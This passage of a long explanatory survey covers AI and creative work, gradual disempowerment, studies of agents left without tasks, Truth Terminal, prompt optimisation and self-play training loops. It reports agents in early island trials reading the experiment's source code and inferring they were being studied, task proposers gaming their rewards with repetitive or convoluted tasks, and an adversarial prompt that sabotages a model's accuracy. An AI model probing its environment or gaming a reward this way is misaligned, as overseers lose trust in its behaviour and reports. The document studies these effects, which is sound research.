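Even if people keep creative work, it may pay very little. If a person spends a day painting a portrait, and this frees enough AI time to make five jingles that sell for two cents each, the person has saved someone ten cents. An employer who doesn't care who paints the portrait won't pay more than that for the day. Human wages hold up only if AI time stays scarce and expensive. Smith thinks limits on computing power could keep it that way, provided that AI systems don't also outbid people for necessities such as energy. When he reposted *Plentiful,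 high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain.

Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the model of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) accepts the principle but points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay. Those tasks need not be creative. When the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked about careers, Hinton recommended plumbing, because he expects machines to take much longer to match people at physical work.

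### Losing influence as well as work

Creative people affect what others admire, fear and think normal, so losing their role could cost people more than jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing it, as people become less necessary to the economy, the state and culture. Their argument about culture runs roughly as follows:

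1. People have always made culture, chosen what to keep and passed it on. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities.
2. AI systems begin to produce most of the stories, music and commentary, and to decide who sees them.
3. Ideas can then spread because they suit those systems, or hold people's attention, even if they are bad for people. They also spread faster than a society can learn to resist them.
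4. The ideas that win affect how people vote, what they buy and how much they hand over to AI, which weakens their influence further.

Sahoo adds that AI companions, tutors and therapists could replace people in conversation, where much of a person's outlook forms. Sahoo argues that cultural loss is hard to fight because it is hard to notice. Someone who loses a job knows it, but culture shapes what people want, so a population whose tastes had drifted might feel that nothing was missing.

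People could also keep their creative jobs but lose influence over culture. A screenwriter who accepts every AI suggestion, for example, still has a salary and a credit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work systematically expresses different values, culture could drift even though each team has a human member. Human influence also depends on how creative work reaches its audience. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), recommendation algorithms put hidden limits on which new forms people discover, and automated moderation may remove the disagreements that lead to creative breakthroughs along with the harmful ones.

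Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, gives the main economic reply to the theory of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that although AI systems may produce most culture, people will still account for most of the demand for it as long as they have most of the money. People exploited by addictive material will visibly do badly and lose status, he argues, and others will copy those who are flourishing. Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people. He admits that his point about culture is not conclusive, and that he found the theory more convincing than he had expected after writing out the strongest case for it.

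Davidson is right that audiences have power. Few people have ever published anything, so most have influenced culture through what they read, repeat and pay for. But his reply works best if their preferences come from outside the culture they consume, which Sahoo denies. Wealth gives people little protection if what they consume also shapes how they spend it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the sociological objection that people resist, whereas Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, societies reflect on what is happening to them, form movements and counter-movements, and sometimes turn against a technology because others are pressing it on them. He expects the course of events to branch or reverse, and thinks serious social conflict is more likely than a smooth decline. The anger at Google's commercial was a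 very small example of such resistance.

Sahoo could answer that resistance will fade as tastes change, but then both protest and silence would fit the theory, which would make it hard to test. Sahoo does propose a measure that wouldn't rely on people noticing their own loss. It is a weighted average of four figures: the human share in making popular works, the human share in deciding who sees them, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and the diversity of what AI produces. A large enough fall in any one of them within a year would trigger a review, even if rises in the others kept the average steady. Counting would be difficult because regulators would have to decide whether a song counts as human if a person chose the subject and picked the best of 50 versions, and a model did the rest.

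## Where a self-directed agent's goals come from

It is hard to say whether a goal is an agent's own when people wrote most of the text around it. Several researchers have studied this question by giving agents no task and recording what the agents did, although every agent still read some human instructions first.

### What the agents read first

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) required a small model, Qwen3-4B, to propose a task if the user hadn't supplied one. They added this step to the usual agent loop and gave the model a folder of files to read and write. Their system prompt also encouraged it to be curious, explore its files and write down what it had done.

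Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time, three times each, on a prompt that included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agents could only save notes and send messages to a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle opened the next. The prompt also called the agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it was not entirely neutral.

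In the much longer island study by Cloos and colleagues, thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents, running inside the coding assistant Claude Code, each spent thirty hours controlling a body on their own copy of a simulated island. The island had hills, a tall column named the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received the scene as a text list of objects and positions, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. The first message they received was "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour the harness cleared the conversation and restored the island, so the agents kept only the files they had written.

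One of the agents' files, which they were told not to edit, described a curious, easily bored character who loved exploring. It began, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The hourly resets also accounted for some of the agents' activity. In earlier trials without resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops.

### What they chose to do

The small model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that tested for square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues think the model chose them because they are common in its training data. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. It explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it tended to reread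 the same files. These observations are informal and come from one small model that had probably never been trained to set tasks, so they are weak evidence of what stronger models would choose.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent using OpenAI's o3 picked ant colonies as its topic, invented a routing algorithm with "negative pheromones" and wrote a simulation it could not run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

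The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 appeared in all three groups. If the model made no difference and every pattern were equally likely, there would be only about a 2% chance that three or more of the six models would each show the same pattern in all their runs. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Szeider set the models to produce very little random variation, so runs of one model on the same prompt aren't fully independent. The operator's replies also mattered. In the Opus run that Szeider describes in detail, the agent asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, learned that the operator was mortal, and then wrote about how a finite life creates meaning.

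The island agents had more to do. They built towers, laid out cubes as constellations, and made up versions of basketball and bowling. One accidentally threw its ring into the sea and built a heart out of blocks in memory of the ring. Another celebrated 50 rounds of juggling two blocks, then noticed that the 50 rounds had taken 2.4 seconds in total, less time than a single throw needs to go up and come down. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire. Agent 12 never left the ground. It drew a figure with the cubes every hour for 25 hours, checking a list of its earlier drawings to avoid repeating one. Some agents also rested, answering the automatic message with a single full stop.

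Cloos and colleagues describe this behavior as play because it included self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agents pursued for their own sake and dropped easily. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

### What thirty hours taught them

Afterwards, the researchers gave the 13 agents four goals, with an hour for each in a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same goals to 13 new agents with empty memory files. Both groups used the same model without retraining, so any difference had to come from the experienced agents' notes.

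| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same as new agents | About the same as experienced agents |

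Editing the agents' notes confirmed that they contained the skills. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same.

Six agents also found a technique that the island's designers didn't know about. A block thrown mid-jump keeps the jump's speed and flies much higher. The designers had described the world to OpenAI's Codex, which wrote the code and added this rule without being asked. One agent took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire with its notes on the technique, and 19 minutes without them.

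The notes also preserved mistakes. Two experienced agents built "tallest" towers of only four blocks, lower than any new agent's. Agent 7, a weak builder, had recorded that throwing blocks was a more reliable way to stack them than placing them. Its tallest-tower score rose significantly after the researchers erased this belief. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and had advised its future self that climbing was "a dead end". Other agents climbed by jumping and moving at the same time, but agent 12 never got onto a platform in its thirty hours or in the tests.

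The experiment compared undirected practice with no practice. It had no group that spent thirty hours on assigned exercises, so it can't show that agents learn more when they choose what to practice.

Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain what the agents did, since the island didn't exist when the model was trained and the agents gained knowledge that helped them later. This is convincing about their knowledge but much less so about their goals. No training text could have told them how to climb the Spire, but bowling, mandalas and the constellation Orion all come from human culture. Even the throwing technique uses the same ordinary physics as throwing a ball from a moving bicycle, which the agents discovered also applied on the island.

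### The model, the wording and the agent's history

The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities when they ran five more agents without the character file, which might encourage exploring by telling agents that they love it. The system prompt for these five covered little more than the agent's folder and how to reach the island. By contrast, agents running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less, even with the character file. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the five Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground.

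So the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the character description. But each company's model ran in its own coding assistant, so the harness changed along with the model. A comparison within the Claude family largely avoids this problem. Another Claude model scored transcripts for signs of play without being told which model had produced them, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

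The agents without the character file were still guided by a lot of text written by humans. The harness repeatedly prompted them to continue doing whatever they wanted. Their memory file, otherwise blank, contained suggested labels such as "verified" and "hypothesis" and an instruction to note what would confirm or refute an idea, which may partly explain why they ran so many experiments. The comparison also relied on a fixed list of activities, so it could have missed a difference in how playfully the agents did them.

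The agents may also have been performing for observers, since a model trained to please people could take "do whatever you want" as a request to be interesting. In early trials with weaker isolation, agents read the island's source code, came across one another's worlds, worked out from the folder names that they were in an experiment, and began to write notes about its purpose.

The wording does seem to explain why the island agents kept busy. Shapira and colleagues' OpenClaw agents were mostly passive, whereas the island agents were prompted again each time they stopped. The small Qwen model also followed its prompt closely when choosing what to do, so strong models may come with more settled habits than weak ones. No experiment has tested this directly by giving strong and weak models the same series of prompts.

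Thirteen copies of the same model, on identical islands with identical instructions, ended up doing very different things. Small random differences in their early outputs led to different experiences, which they wrote down and reread every hour. Agent 12 may have kept drawing for so long partly because its mistake about jumping had led it to rule out the island's other main attraction. If so, nobody gave it a preference for drawing, and the preference didn't come directly from the training data either. The researchers haven't tested this explanation.

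### Truth Terminal and its human editor

Outside a laboratory, a person may also be choosing among an agent's outputs. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began posting on X in June 2024, was for a time the most famous AI system that appeared to have ambitions. It said it wanted to plant trees, buy property and escape "into the wild". When the investor Marc Andreessen offered it a grant, it asked for its own processor, money to adjust its model and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", as IBTimes reported in *Permissionless Funding*. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a stranger created a cryptocurrency named after the bot's favourite obscene meme. The bot endorsed it, and within about a month its total value exceeded $1 billion.

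A widely shared post credited all this to AI systems that had invented a meme, become obsessed with it and spread it. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become…* reported doubts about this account at the time. Andy Ayrey, the artist and researcher in New Zealand who created the bot, said then that he didn't write its posts and had deleted only two of them.

This was a poor measure of Ayrey's influence, because he exerted most of it before anything was published. Walker (2025) reports in the BBC feature *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that Truth Terminal can't post without Ayrey's input. If it is about to post something truly horrible, he prompts it for more possible responses, though he tries to choose the one that best represents its intent. He considers it "irresponsible" to let the bot run with no human involved. He similarly told Agnew, in *Andy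 Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, "I select branches".

Selecting which answers to publish can make an occasional theme look like a lasting goal. Suppose a model mentions escaping in one answer out of ten. If an editor generates 20 answers a day, the chance that at least one mentions escaping is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An editor who liked the theme could publish such an answer on most days, and escape would look to readers like the bot's main goal.

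Ayrey took more care than this over the cryptocurrency. He asked the bot several times whether it endorsed the coin, and by his account it said yes nearly every time, so he approved the post. Tech Policy Press, in *The rise and fall and rise again*, aptly calls him "the agent's agent". Asking repeatedly is a reasonable way to test whether a model leans in one direction, but Ayrey is the only source for the result, and he also received coins. He had also helped to create the leaning, because he had trained the underlying model, Meta's Llama, on transcripts of his conversations with Claude Opus, which he had used as a diary.

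It is hard to prove that an agent has no such editor. In *Setting your pet rock free*, Nous Research points out that a developer can control an agent's memory, the loop that runs it, its accounts and its model, and calls the usual arrangement a "puppet show". In its own experiment, Nous Research handed a social media account over to a program that posted every 30 minutes. Removing the developer's access this way could show that nobody is choosing the posts, but someone still wrote the program and picked the model. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, raises similar doubts. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* notes that people can run the posting commands by hand, so a striking post there may not come from an agent.

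### Whether the goals are the agent's own

Sceptics can trace almost every goal in these cases to something that people wrote. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the three patterns. Nachkov and colleagues say that the implementation and the system prompt always constrain an agent's goals, however vague the prompt is. Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist whom Walker interviewed, goes further and says that current models are "kind of dead" when nobody is prompting them and "don't want anything."

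The usual reply is that people's goals have outside sources too. Nobody chooses their genes, their native language or the games they learn as children, and a child who had never heard of bowling would be unlikely to set up ten pins. Agnew, research director at CIP, told Ayrey that human agency is "a collectively-produced phenomenon" and doesn't belong to the individual, and Ayrey agreed.

This reply defeats the simplest sceptical argument, because if a goal with outside causes can't be one's own, nobody has goals of their own. But an agent's goals may still not belong to it in the way that a person's do, because some outside causes seem to make a goal less one's own than others do. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean has an easygoing professor brainwashed so that she acquires the values of her most industrious colleague. Most people feel that only the colleague's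 values are really her own, because the brainwashing bypassed the professor's judgement.

Training a model from scratch doesn't fit this story well, because the model has no earlier values to override. In that respect, it is more like raising an infant. Training a finished model on one man's diary, as Ayrey did, looks more like what happened to the professor. A system prompt differs from both, because the harness can replace it between calls, and a purpose that a single new sentence can change is hardly the agent's own.

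Asking an agent what it wants doesn't help much in finding where its goals come from. At the end of his runs, Szeider had each of the six models read each of the 18 histories as if it were its own past and rate its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). On average, GPT-5 gave its own histories 1.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own 8.3. When GPT-5 read Sonnet's histories as its own past, it rated itself at 3.7. The question was about experience, not goals, but the ratings depended so much on which model answered that an agent's statement that it "really" wants something deserves little weight.

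### Observations that would separate the two readings

To tell whether a goal is an agent's own, it would be more useful to observe how the goal responds to rewording, distractions and new facts than to look for its source in the training data. Both sides of the debate expect to find a source there, so finding one can't settle the question. A person who wants to finish a mural will usually still want to if someone rephrases the request, will turn down some distractions, and will change plans on learning that the wall is due for demolition. If an agent's goal only reflects its training and latest prompt, it should depend on phrasing at least as much as on facts.

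| Change | If the goal is an echo | If it works as a person's goal does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning | The goal often changes | The goal usually survives | Nachkov and colleagues found their model's tasks very sensitive to wording, while Cloos and colleagues saw little effect from removing the character file |
| Tell the agent that it may stop | It stops | It sometimes carries on | Untested in these studies, which all kept the agents going |
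| Suggest something else to do | It takes up the latest suggestion | It sometimes refuses, even at a cost | The small Qwen model followed its user's suggestions, then forgot them |
| Correct a false belief in its notes | What it does in its free time changes no more than after any other edit | What it does changes to fit the facts | Tested only on assigned goals |

The results could well differ between models, and an agent might pass some of these tests and fail others. Passing them all wouldn't satisfy Stelzer, who doubts that there is anyone there to want anything. But the remaining disagreement would be about consciousness, and people could still predict what the agent would do, which is mostly what its owner needs to know.

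Agent 12 would be a good subject for the last test. Researchers could delete its note about jumping from one copy, delete an unrelated note of the same length from another, and leave both on the island for thirty more hours with no task. If only the first copy took up climbing, the agent's drawings would look like a choice based on its belief about jumping. If both kept drawing, the habit probably had little to do with that belief. The original study's runs cost about $8,000 in total for model use, so this test would be cheap.

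## How well machines write their own prompts and training tasks

Nachkov and colleagues let a small Qwen model choose its own tasks, and it mostly set itself beginners' exercises. Other researchers trained a closely related model to set itself maths problems, rewarding it for problems of the right difficulty, and its scores on standard tests rose by several points. Models can also rewrite their own prompts when they are given a score to improve, which is the older and simpler use of the idea.

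### Searching for better prompts

Automatic prompt optimisation works by trial and error. A person supplies example tasks and a way to score the answers. A model writes several versions of a prompt, software scores each version on the examples, and the model revises the best ones. These steps repeat until the budget runs out.

The approach became popular in late 2022 with Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues. They showed a model some questions with their answers, asked it to guess the instruction behind them, and kept the guesses that scored best. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published OPRO, which also shows the model its earlier prompts and their scores. On school maths problems, OPRO's best prompt for Google's PaLM 2 was an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. It scored about 80%, against 72% for "Let's think step by step", a well-known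 human-written prompt. Promptbreeder, another DeepMind system from 2023, evolves both its prompts and the instructions for rewriting them.

A score tells the model that a prompt failed but not why. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues let the model read a record of each failure as well:

1. The software picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the one a person wrote.
2. It runs this prompt on a few example tasks and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message.
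3. A model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. The software runs the new prompt on the same tasks. If it beats the old one, it joins the pool, and the software scores it on a larger set of examples.
5. When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best average on the larger set.

The first step, choosing which prompt to revise, greatly affects the result. Suppose one prompt solves examples 1 to 8 and another solves only 9 and 10. A search that always revised the top scorer would never return to the second prompt, even though it contains something the first lacks. GEPA therefore keeps prompts that do best on at least one example, and picks a prompt more often the more examples it leads on. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the top scorer.

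GEPA, which rewrites a model's prompt, raised the average score of Qwen3 8B across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9 and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, raised Qwen3 8B's average only to 48.9, although it used 24,000 attempts per benchmark and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning did score higher on competition maths, 38 to 32, possibly because clearer instructions help less when the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

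The people who wrote the starting prompts put little effort into them. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several documents. For the second of its two searches, the starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced this with a much longer prompt, with instructions to search for what the first search missed. For example, if the question is about a region's population and the first search found only one parish, the model should look up the region. With both models, scores rose most on HotpotQA, by 20 points for Qwen3 8B and 31 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

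A competent engineer would probably have included much of that advice. The experiment didn't compare the software with skilled prompt writers who had the same examples and an afternoon to work on them, so it shows that software can do this job cheaply, but not whether it does it better than an expert. Both models are also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might need less explanation.

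A side experiment by Agrawal and colleagues is better evidence for machine search. They reversed the score, so GEPA looked for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. It found one that cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, mainly by adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The model usually ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. Few people would have guessed that these sentences could lower accuracy so much, so even an expert has reason to test a prompt. The experiment also supports Willison's point that someone must choose the score, because the same program will improve a prompt or ruin it depending on which score it is told to maximise.

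### Absolute Zero, step by step

Prompt optimisers still practise on tasks that people supply. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on tasks that it invented for itself. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would give a certain output, or write the program from several examples and a short description. One round works like this:

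1. **Propose.** As proposer, the model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input for it.
2. **Check the task.** Python runs the program twice. The harness rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give two different outputs. For the rest, the output becomes part of the answer key.
3. **Solve.** As solver, the same model attempts the task several times by reasoning about the code, and Python checks its answers.
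4. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the model for both roles together, rewarding useful tasks and correct answers.

The verifier here is Python, which produces the answer key and checks the solver's answers. The proposer can therefore write a program too complicated for it to trace and still get a reliable answer by running it. This is why code suits this kind of training so well.

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

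reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

When the solver attempts a task eight times, the reward is 0 if it never succeeds or always succeeds, and 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, if it succeeds twice. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose a reward that peaks when the solver is split evenly:

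reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

R-Zero's tasks are maths questions in ordinary language, so the system can't check answers by running a program. Instead, it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and p is the share of attempts that match it. A further penalty, not shown in the table, discourages repeated questions.

| Attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero, if this many are correct | R-Zero, if this many match the most common answer |
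|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot happen |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared these rewards within its own system. The average score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with SPICE's own, which also peaks at a 50% success rate. This is one experiment on one small model, but the result makes sense because reinforcement learning works by comparing good attempts with bad ones, and a task that the solver gets right half the time supplies plenty of both.

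### How much the models gained

Absolute Zero raised the average score on coding and maths benchmarks by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. All three were code-specialised versions of Qwen2.5. Although the training tasks were all about code, the 7-billion-parameter model improved more in maths than in coding, and its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1.

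That model's overall average also beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points, but three of the models trained on such problems did better in maths alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

Silver and Sutton's argument implies that the advantage of self-set tasks over human-set ones should grow with model size. Absolute Zero's gains grew with size, but R-Zero added 6.5 points to a 4-billion-parameter model and only 5.5 to an 8-billion-parameter one. SPICE's gains also shrank with size, from 9.1 points to 5.7. The larger models may have gained less because they started with higher scores and had less room to improve. None of these experiments compared human-set and self-set tasks across a range of model sizes, so the prediction remains largely untested.

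Huang and colleagues found that training on R-Zero's questions improved the 4-billion-parameter model about as much as training on a set of human-labelled problems. The model scored 2.35 points higher when it trained with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems than when it trained on those problems alone.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the tasks in this last stage of training. The base models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text, code and mathematics. One task that Zhao and colleagues report uses Heron's formula for the area of a triangle, which the proposer had learned in that earlier training. People also created Python, chose the types of task, wrote the prompts for both roles and decided which packages were too risky. The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though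 Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without one.

The base model's knowledge clearly affected the results. The code-specialised 7-billion-parameter model initially scored lower in maths than the ordinary version, but scored higher after the same training.

Training the proposer to write better tasks had only a small effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. When they trained only the solver, the average score fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, which help it avoid repeating itself. The base model could evidently already write useful programming exercises, provided that the software pushed it towards variety and discarded the broken ones. Training the proposer mattered more in R-Zero, where it added about 4.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

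These are small models in academic experiments, but large developers also use model-written tasks. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described an automated system that had built more than 1,800 simulated environments for training agents. An AI agent wrote both the tasks and the programs that checked the solutions. DeepSeek designed the system to produce tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, so it depends on verifiers as much as Absolute Zero does.

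### Why the loops stall

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a loop could keep inventing tasks that improved its solver. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on maths problems that it hadn't trained on peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. They date the decline from round 9, though by their own figures accuracy was already down to 38.3% in round 8.

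The model became less reliable, and it could no longer solve many of the problems even with eight attempts at each. The share it could solve this way fell from 75% at the peak to 56% at the end. Its correct solutions also became less varied. Absolute Zero and the other methods in the comparison showed the same rise, plateau and decline. Huang and colleagues had found earlier that a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round of R-Zero, and the 4-billion model peaked after three.

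One cause is repetition, because a proposer that generates a question of the right difficulty can get more reward by repeating it with different numbers. R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and reduces the reward for those in large groups. Removing this penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score by 3.3 points. But the penalty compares wording, so a proposer could still repeat the same calculation in word problems about different subjects, such as trains and wages.

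Proposers can also earn the reward without setting useful tasks. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every proof. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it drifted towards long, convoluted theorems. By the end, over 80% of them had conclusions made up of statements joined by "or". Lean never accepted a false proof, but it could not check whether a theorem was worth proving. The theorems were of the right difficulty, yet the solver learned little from them that helped with the problems the researchers wanted solved.

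A weak verifier can also let the solver learn its own mistakes. Suppose R-Zero's solver answers a question ten times and gets 12 on six attempts and 14 on four. Even if the correct answer is 14, the system will record 12, the more common answer, and reward the solver for giving it. R-Zero keeps a question when three to seven of the ten answers agree, so this one would enter the training set. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of recorded answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, as judged by GPT-4o.

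### Filtering the tasks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that which tasks enter the training set matters more than how accurate the reward is. Their solver had to predict the output of Python programs, and got about 14% right before training. They varied how it earned its reward, and whether a filter first removed programs that failed to run or gave different outputs on two runs.

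| How the solver earns its reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the output recorded by Python | 71% | Under 1% |
| Matching its own other answers | 67% | Under 1% |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A solver rewarded for matching Python's output also failed, because the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on chance, such as the order in which Python printed a collection of items. The solver could not predict those outputs by reasoning, so it learned nothing from the reward.

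To separate the two effects, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where each program always gives the same number. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for matching the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%, depending on the proposer's reward. The filter had therefore been protecting the solver from both impossible questions and its own false consensus.

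They also tried a filter that missed some of the faulty programs. When it let through just 5% of them, the solver's answers began to agree with one another much more often than they were correct. Its accuracy on the test questions didn't collapse until the filter let through about 40%, so a developer who watched only the test scores could miss the problem for a long time.

Agreement is less safe in R-Zero than these results suggest. Pu and colleagues' agreement reward worked well only because Python had already screened the tasks, and R-Zero has no equivalent check for questions written in words. It keeps only questions with middling agreement, which removes some bad ones but can't detect when a confident majority is wrong.

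### Fresh material and better questions

SPICE brings in new information by giving the proposer documents to read:

1. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents.
2. It writes a question and takes the answer from the passage.
3. The solver tries to answer without seeing the passage.
4. The proposer earns most when the solver succeeds about half the time.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later it generated a problem about an imaginary alien world with a moon the size of ours and a star the size of our Sun. The problem was to find how far away the star must be for the moon to cover it exactly. Solving it takes several steps of reasoning, but the answer still comes from the passage.

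On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, SPICE raised the average score from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Documents also allow questions on subjects where Python can't check the answers. But a document may be wrong, or the proposer may misread it, so the answers are less reliable than a program's output. The method also makes training depend on human work again, since people wrote much of the text in the document collections.

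Bailey and colleagues kept the verifier and added a judge for the questions. For each theorem that the solver couldn't yet prove, the proposer wrote a simpler related one. Another copy of the model, the Guide, scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the theorem's difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so a convoluted theorem earned little reward even if its difficulty was right.

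With the Guide, training continued to help for much longer. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of some 3,300 problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts at each. This comparison somewhat favors the small model, which had made up to 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison, and Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that their method would eventually solve about 7% more problems than it would.

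The Guide's judgement came partly from people. During a long trial run, the researchers read the proposer's theorems, identified their faults and instructed the Guide to give theorems with those faults lower scores. Most of the target problems also came from existing collections of human mathematics. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a more direct way to use human judgement, in which the proposer receives a few human-written questions and a filter keeps tasks of medium difficulty.

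Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, offer a mathematical account of why variety helps. They model theorems as points in a network that links related ones. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the proposer moves from theorem to theorem at random. Real proposers tend to drift towards artificially complex theorems, so Chen and Li suggest choosing theorems that keep the training set diverse. Their proof assumes an idealised prover, but it fits with Absolute Zero's results, in which variety mattered more than training the proposer.

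### Knowing when to stop

If a loop is going to decline, its developers can at least stop it in time. Wang and colleagues train a very small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how hard it finds the next round's text to predict:

information gain = average difficulty of the new text − average difficulty of the old text

Training stops once the gain is below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. For example, if the first gain was 0.5 and the latest two were 0.04 and 0.03, training would stop. In the 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

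Across six methods, this rule raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the result of picking each method's best round in hindsight. It did so without test questions with known answers. It shares a weakness with rewarding a program for surprise, since nonsense is also hard to predict. It also only preserves the gains a loop has already made. For further gains, Wang and colleagues added outside problems that resembled the model's failures, which raised the maths average by another 2.1 points.

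### Tasks without an answer key

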